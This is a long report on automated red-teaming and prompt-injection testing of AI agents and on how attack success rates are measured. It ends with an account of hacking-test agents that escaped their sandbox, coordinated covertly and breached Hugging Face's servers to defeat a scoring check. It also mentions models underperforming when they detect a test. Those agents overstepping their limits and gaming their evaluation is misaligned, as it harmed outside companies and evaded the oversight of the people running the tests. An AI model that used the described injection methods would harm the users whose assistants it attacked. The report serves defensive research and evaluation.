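A score that records only success or failure gives the attacker model little help at the start. If the first hundred messages all fail, the scores don't show which came closest. Shi and colleagues therefore give partial credit, based on how many characters separate the target's output from the tool call the attacker wants. An assistant that emails the attacker without the private data has come closer to a leak than one that writes an ordinary summary. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 and gave its comments to the attacker model.

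The simplest tests skip the fourth step and run a fixed list of known attacks. This takes few resources and makes it easy to compare two versions of a product. But a developer can train a model to resist every attack on the list without making it resist any others. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes ASTRAL, a tool that generates new tests automatically and exposes substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed lists do.

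Other designs search by having an ordinary language model rewrite some of the best messages so far, without changing the model's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' design, the model writes eight candidates per round and can query the target up to 800 times.

In reinforcement learning, the developer also adjusts the attacker model's weights to make it more likely to produce messages like those that scored well. Progress can be sudden. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few messages that partly worked and quickly refined them.

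Two free tools automate much of this work. Nvidia's garak mainly runs fixed tests. It sends a model many probes for problems such as jailbreaks and data leaks, and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building longer attacks. It can rewrite messages, have an attacker model converse with the target, and score the results.

### Why the attacker needs a reward for novelty

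If one style of message fools the email assistant nine times in ten, reinforcement learning makes the attacker model use that style more often, and any other style it tries will probably receive less reward. The model soon produces near-copies of the same message. Even a thousand successful copies give the engineers only one weakness to fix.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this at OpenAI by having the attacker model make several attempts in a row and rewarding it for new tactics. The basic idea is to reward success and add a bonus for novelty. With simple addition, however, a useless but original message would still earn the bonus. The researchers therefore multiply the terms. After the first attempt in a sequence, the reward is:

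Reward = success × novelty × brevity

Novelty is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. A failed message earns almost nothing however original it is, and so does an exact copy of a successful one. The brevity term is meant to stop the attacker model from padding its messages with arbitrary text to make them look different. The first attempt has nothing earlier to compare with, so it earns credit for staying close to an example instead. The examples come from a varied list of goals, which another model helps to write.

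The team tested the method on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, a variety of 0 means all the messages have the same style.

| Attacker model | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Given an example, with no further training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without a novelty reward | 96% | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The 79% counts every reply that OpenAI's moderation software classed as unsafe, but only about 3% of attacks achieved the goal assigned to the attacker model. The attacker model had learned varied ways to get unsafe replies from the target, but largely did not follow its instructions about what those replies should contain. In a separate test on indirect prompt injection, which counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the assigned goal, the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

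Results also differed considerably between training runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards that compare new attacks with old ones can become less effective as training continues. These rewards reduce repetition, but someone still needs to read a sample of the attacks to see how different they are.

### Gemini before and after training

Google DeepMind's tests closely resemble an attack on the email assistant. The software gives Gemini an invented conversation that includes private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses its email tool to send the correct number to the attacker's address. In a second scenario, the attack arrives in a calendar event and succeeds only if Gemini copies the number into the event's description, where the attacker can read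 it.

A real attacker would not know what the user had said earlier, so Shi and colleagues develop each message on one set of conversations and test it on 500 others. They report the success rate of the best message each method found. A rate of 70% therefore means a single message led to data theft in 350 of the 500 conversations.

They used three main methods of attack. In Actor-Critic, one model writes messages and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the desired tool call. Beam Search starts with a blunt request and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that raise the probability. TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning") uses only Gemini's output, and develops the most promising messages and drops the rest. In every scenario, at least one method had a success rate above 70% against an undefended Gemini 2.0. Developing a highly successful message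 cost less than $10.

The team then used a fourth method to turn successful attack messages into thousands of variants. They paired these with safe responses, in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the injected instruction. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario tested whether the training also protected against attacks that used a different tool.

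| Scenario and method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. Most of it comes from Beam Search, whose success rate fell by about 85 points on average. The average fall was only about 29 points for the two methods that write readable sentences. An attacker can choose the method, so the defender should pay most attention to the highest success rate in each scenario. Training cut that rate roughly in half for email and hardly changed it for the calendar.

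The team also tested Gemini 2.5 with old attacks, using 1,799 test cases with messages developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. These cases involved other tools, so the 18% is not directly comparable with the 94.6% in the table. But a company that had tested only the old messages would have thought its new model much safer than it was.

The team had found a similar problem when it added eight separate defences to Gemini 2.0 and attacked each with the three methods. Attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as older ones in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the older attacks did better, possibly because the defence disrupted the signal that guided the search without making the model much safer. Testers should therefore try both older attacks and ones developed against the defended model.

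Combining defences helped most. The team added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, TAP attacks in the calendar scenario succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the trained Gemini 2.5. However, users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example when it books a flight. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

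The training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general performance, which removes one common objection to this kind of defence. But the team used the same attack methods for training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how well Gemini 2.5 would resist an unfamiliar method. The team also tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, which would make real attacks harder.

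### OpenAI's attacker for a browser agent

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker that can plan much longer attacks. The company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use on Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker can lead the browser's agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

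eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration in which the attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while going through the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A tester who checked only for leaked files would have missed this attack because it steals nothing. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

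TechInformed reports that OpenAI released a newly trained model for the browser agent and tightened its safeguards in December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI keeps training new versions against its best attacker and prioritises attacks that still succeed, according to ITPro. This is a sensible response to the problem Google DeepMind encountered, because a defence trained only on older attacks can look stronger than it is.

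Continuous training still protects mainly against the kinds of attack that OpenAI's own software can find. Fortune (2025) reports that the company compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Twelve published defences

Several of the Google DeepMind researchers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and used far more computing power.

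Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by marking untrusted text or by repeating the user's request after it. Three more train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that look for malicious text. The last two depend on something the attacker is unlikely to know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON reports an attack, since the call must have come from the untrusted text.

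The team added seven of the twelve to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested them on tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's own, and the adaptive attack is the search by rewriting described above.

| Added defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
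| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON had perfect results against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack beat both most of the time. PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks when using it. A company that chose a defence from the fixed-attack results alone would get much less protection than it expected and might also lose customers.

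The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. Adaptive attacks reached 98% against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of training against jailbreaks. They also succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, which trains models to resist injections, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key.

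Many successful messages presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. This helps explain why repeating the user's request did little to stop these attacks, since the agent still appeared to be carrying out that request. Filters also had trouble catching the messages because nothing in them looked obviously malicious. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers.

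The team made generous assumptions about the attacker. For example, it let the attack software see how confident each filter was that a message was malicious. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant would not usually see this, but could buy an account and practise on it. The successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed only 13 to 46 queries. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini succeeded less often, between 47% and 81% of the time across the same conditions. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too, but did not test this.

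They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injected instruction could not have added a step to such a plan, so the attack would certainly have failed. Like the strict permissions recommended for the email assistant, these defences rule out some legitimate requests. The study is strong evidence against relying on filters, prompts or training alone, but it does not show that every defence fails.

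### People and programs compared

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search software attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the software succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the software had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the software.

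Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, report a seemingly opposite result. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, where anyone can try to make a protected model reveal a secret. Users who automated their attacks eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. These rates are per challenge; only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

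The users chose their own methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of automation. People who can write an attack program probably know more about security, and those who bother to write one are probably more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. The manual group therefore includes many visitors who tried a few messages and left, and some of them might have succeeded with more patience.

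The automated group also includes people who worked partly by hand, so the 69.5% does not describe software working alone. If someone failed by hand, then wrote a program and succeeded, the whole effort counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate easy challenges. On its own, this would lower automation's overall success rate, since programs would face harder tasks. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to work by hand or with software, and give everyone the same challenges and amount of time.

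Both studies can be right. Mulla and colleagues counted each person separately, and many of their users were beginners. In the contest, one success by anyone was enough. A program may well beat a typical person and still lose to the best of several hundred. A company that wants to know whether its email assistant can withstand attack should care about the best attackers, because only one has to succeed.

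Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and use software to try out the variations. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues that automation should support human testers rather than replace them. The Crucible data give only limited support to this advice, because users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9%. But many of those who combined the two may have turned to software only after getting stuck, which would mean their challenges were harder. The contest is better evidence for using both, because people found attacks there that the software had missed.

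## How red-team results are measured

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. For example, testers might send an email assistant messages with hidden instructions and report a success rate of 1%. That figure means little on its own because it depends on how many attempts the testers made, what they were trying to achieve, how skilled they were, and who or what judged the results.

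Even the definition of attack success rate varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that, despite the name, researchers usually report the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. If testers try to steal 50 files, send 20 messages for each, and get one file with one message, a report could give the attack success rate as 2% (the share of files stolen) or 0.1% (the share of messages that worked).

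### The goal and the attacker

A stricter definition of success lowers the measured success rate. In the 2026 contest on indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. If an email assistant sent out private files but mentioned this in its summary, the attack did not count. The contest's success rate of about 3% therefore leaves out any harmful actions that the agents revealed. The rule is reasonable because a user who notices a theft can respond to it, but a company worried about leaks would also want a rate that includes the revealed actions.

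An attacker's persistence can matter as much as their goal. In May 2026 the technology company Cisco published tests of 15 commercial models, using single messages and conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. The user typed these attacks, so they are closer to jailbreaks than to the stranger's email. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates, among others.

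| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro was the weakest of these five against single messages but did far better than Gemini and Grok in conversation. Another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest rate of successful attacks in conversation of all 15 models, at about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Grok's rate in conversation fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when its reasoning mode was switched on.

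Small differences in the table are less reliable than large ones. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations in total, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly. With so few, chance alone could produce the gap in conversation results between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The gap between either of them and Gemini is much too large to be explained by chance alone.

### Repeated attempts

Even a weak attack becomes dangerous when the attacker can repeat it. If each message to the email assistant has an independent 1% chance of stealing a file, then for 100 messages:

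Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker can send one message to each of 100 users instead of 100 messages to one person, who might become suspicious. The chance of at least one theft is the same.

This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half of the scenarios have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none, perhaps because a fixed rule prevents the assistant from sending files in those cases. The average is still 1%, but the share of scenarios that the attacker can expect to break after 100 attempts is:

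0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

The difference grows with more attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker would break nearly every scenario in the first case but could never break more than half in the second. A developer who knows only the average rate cannot tell which case applies, so testers should record the result for each scenario separately.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rate is fairly close to this estimate at ten attempts but far below it at 100, most likely because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

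Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied this growth directly. Their method makes random changes to a forbidden request, such as altering its characters, and sends new versions until one works or the attacker has used up N attempts. Across many models, the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model's results. In an invented example, a tenfold increase in N halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A rate of 10% after 10 attempts would become 32% after 100, 56% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. The success rate keeps rising, but each increase takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. Hughes and colleagues used the pattern to forecast success rates from a tenth of the samples, which makes testing much cheaper.

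*Escaping Alignment*, a 2026 paper, questions how far such forecasts can go. It agrees that averaging over requests of varying difficulty can produce something like a power law, but finds that the success rate does not follow a clean one. It also suggests that an apparent change of pattern at very large N comes from the limited size of the datasets. Developers can reasonably use a fitted curve to plan their tests, but a curve fitted to 100 attempts is weak evidence about results at 10,000.

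The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that a rate for N attempts is meaningful only if the message or the system's response varies by chance. If the email assistant always gives the same response to the same text, sending that text 100 times counts as one attempt. As a check, the paper recommends counting how many distinct responses the N attempts produced.

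### What a clean result shows

Testers may find no successful attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). After 300 failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

At a success rate just under 1% per message, someone who sent 100 messages would have up to about a 63% chance of at least one successful theft. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about one in 10,000 per message, and showing this by the same method would take some 30,000 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, the bound would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one message mainly test one idea, so someone with a different idea may succeed on the first try.

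In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs calculates when a clean result, meaning no observed harm, is good evidence. Kaur compares how likely a clean result is if harm occurs at a given rate and if it occurs half as often. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it strongly favours the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test. Benchmarks of ordinary size can therefore support claims about common failures but not about rare ones, which include some of the most dangerous.

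Better attacks help more than larger numbers of weak ones. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign of this kind would be as informative as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts from a benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1%.

These measurements assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Kaur warns that models can deliberately underperform when they detect that they are being evaluated. A model that recognised a test mailbox as fake might likewise treat its messages with unusual caution, so the test would underestimate the danger in a real mailbox.

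### Mistakes by the judge

The judge in a large test is usually software, and it makes mistakes. Suppose the true success rate against the email assistant is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of the successful attacks but wrongly flags 3% of the failures. The reported rate will be:

(0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.03) = 0.018 + 0.029 ≈ 4.7%

More than half of the reported successes are false alarms because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones. The errors also make progress harder to see. If the developer cuts the true success rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 3.9%, and if the developer stops every attack, the reported rate will still be 3%.

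Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. Suppose testers count a scenario as broken if the judge flags any of 100 attempts. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one attempt in 95% of scenarios, even for an assistant that never leaks anything. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with fewer false alarms might give more accurate results as the number of attempts grows.

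Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false alarm rate, then dividing by the difference between the share of successes caught and the false alarm rate. In the example, (4.74 − 3) ÷ 0.87 gives the true rate of 2%. To learn the error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

Each system needs its own correction, because a judge can assess one system more accurately than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes with each. They also cite real results in which changing the judge changed which model looked safer. A judge based on fixed rules gave a jailbreak success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and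 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Even a simple program that checks for stolen files can be wrong. For example, if it checks only sent mail, it will miss data sent out through an image link.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity well, which they call measurement validity. To meet these conditions, researchers need to state what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and what resources and knowledge the attacker has.

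One of the paper's examples fails the first condition. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 2 13B model, compared with 31% for an established method. But they collected 392 responses to each forbidden request with their own method and selected the most promising one, while the other method got only one final response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the extra responses could explain much of the gap.

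Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent forbidden requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B model 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and allows it many attempts should show that it beats simple repetition.

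Measurements can also fail because the requests are harmless. The same earlier study, by Junjie Chu and colleagues, counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the study's ten requests about political activities would clearly breach OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. The equivalent mistake in a test of the email assistant would be to count an attack as successful because a stranger's message got the assistant to add a greeting to its summary.

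To compare two email assistants fairly, testers would give both the same files and tools, the same number of attempts and a judge whose errors they had checked on each assistant. Testers can give each assistant's attackers the same budget instead of using a shared list of messages, which leaves out attackers who adapt to each system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a related approach and ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost includes the effect of repeated attempts and is easier than a percentage success rate to compare with what the attacker stands to gain.

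### Prompt injection figures in system cards

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the tests it went through. Two cards from autumn 2026 cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, models that a company might choose for an email assistant.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, states that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model more simply as more resistant to prompt injection. The card's summary adds that, without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models tested as agents. A model can therefore become more resistant to prompt injection and still be more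 willing to help a malicious user.

OpenAI's card followed in November. According to passages the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, Sol, so it adjusted what they refuse. OpenAI also reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, which makes its test results harder to interpret.

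These statements from Anthropic and OpenAI are not comparable. Each developer compares its model with its own earlier model, and one statement concerns instructions from a third party while the other concerns requests from the user. A buyer could not use them to decide which model would better protect a mailbox.

Earlier cards from 2026 contain figures, but these were also hard to compare. The news site VentureBeat found that one developer scored robustness to known prompt injection attacks in one setting, while another reported the per-attempt success rate of an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. It also found that Google's documents for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance without giving a number.

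Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. According to VentureBeat, its system card of 5 February 2026 separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. The success rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In one test without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, the rate at that point was 57.1%.

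Opus 5, released in July, did much better. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). This is a far better comparison because both models faced the same benchmark and number of attempts. However, Anthropic published it in its own card, and developers are more likely to publish comparisons they win.

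The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of browser agents, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the second result would still be consistent with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The results are a large improvement on earlier models, but they do not prove that the problem is solved, and real attackers will adapt to the new safeguards.

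### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

If one organisation tests every model in the same way, buyers no longer have to reconcile the developers' cards. Gray Swan launched such a service, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It lists 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. The benchmarks cover hazards such as indirect prompt injection, help with chemical and biological weapons, and agents that cheat at their tasks.

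The gap between the most and least resistant models is larger than any plausible error by a judge could explain. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the share of prompt injection tests in which attackers succeeded within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had the highest, 94.3%.

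Readers still have to check what each figure counts. The tracker's scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of success within one attempt, not 15. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, an attempt was a single message from a participant, and Nemotron's rate was 11.4%. That rate and the 94.3% are for the same model, but the attacks, their goals and the counting methods differed. Counting messages also makes a model that fails only after many messages look safer than it is. If an attacker succeeds on the twentieth message of a conversation, the success rate by this measure is 5%, even though the attack worked.

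The contest also shows how much attackers vary. Of its 4,508 participants, 1,179 got a model to break its rules at least once. A company that hired a few testers at random from this group could easily conclude that its assistant was secure.

The tracker's funding only partly supports its claim to independence. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Some of the tracker's money therefore probably comes from companies whose models it rates. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and also has models in the results. The poor scores of its Nemotron models are some evidence against favouritism, although Nvidia did not help develop the prompt injection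 benchmark.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are realistic or the judge is accurate. The company lets others reuse its published results, which helps them examine the numbers but does not replace inspecting the tests.

### The charge of security theatre

These statistics help in assessing Feffer and Sinha's 2024 warning that red teaming can become "security theater". A company could produce a reassuring number without reporting anything false by counting single attempts, using old attacks, defining success narrowly and leaving out the judge's error rate. Cisco's researchers similarly say that tests using only single messages risk "safetywashing", according to SC Media. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in the subject, but its results support the point.

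A related criticism is that red teaming cannot adequately assess harms that arise when people use AI in society. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023), who made this argument in their study of the public contest at DEF CON. A test of the email assistant might show that it resists injections but not reveal that employees have started to approve every message it drafts without reading it.

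The usual reply is that red teaming exists to find faults. If testers get one private file out of the mailbox, they have proved that the theft is possible, and the developer can act on that without knowing how often it would work. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism because a list of newly discovered failures requires no measurement. Kaur accepts the statistical objections but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. A reproducible failure shows that a system is capable of that behaviour, however many other tests find no fault.

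The reply defends the work well, but not every claim that companies base on it. A company can say that its testers found certain faults and that it fixed them without giving a success rate. To support a claim that its testers found the assistant secure, it needs to report the number of attempts, the goal, the attackers' skill and the judge's error rate. Even then, the results support only an upper limit on the danger from similar attacks.

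Kaur's analysis also suggests that a test is informative only if a secure system and an insecure one would be likely to get different results. Testing the email assistant with the same messages its developer used to train it is uninformative, because both kinds of system would probably pass.

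## Security tests that reached real systems

Testing an agent's hacking ability can harm people outside the company that runs the test. Testers want to know the most a criminal could do with the model, so they give a capable model hacking tools and difficult targets. Developers also usually switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests in their products, since the test would otherwise measure the classifiers as well as the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times.

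Outsiders then depend mostly on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the agent works, for protection. An email assistant under test might never come across a gap in its sandbox, but a hacking agent looks for gaps because it is being tested on its skill at finding them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof.

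According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents had no direct internet access. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal package service. Many agents shared the same login. OpenAI assumed that the agents could not use Artifactory to reach the internet or one another.

That assumption had already failed in May. Agents in training runs began to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs the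 shared login and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents, and about 1,200 found a message board that one agent had set up inside Artifactory. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login details they had found exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's live servers,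 obtained internal passwords and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but expected the program to reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

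Impossible tasks seem to have mattered more. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed as intended but had plenty of time to keep trying often turned to other methods.

METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI gave it free access to models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

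Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July, according to a timeline by the writer Philipp Dubach, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, other agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems and set off an alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its own likely involvement that day and told the public on 21 July.

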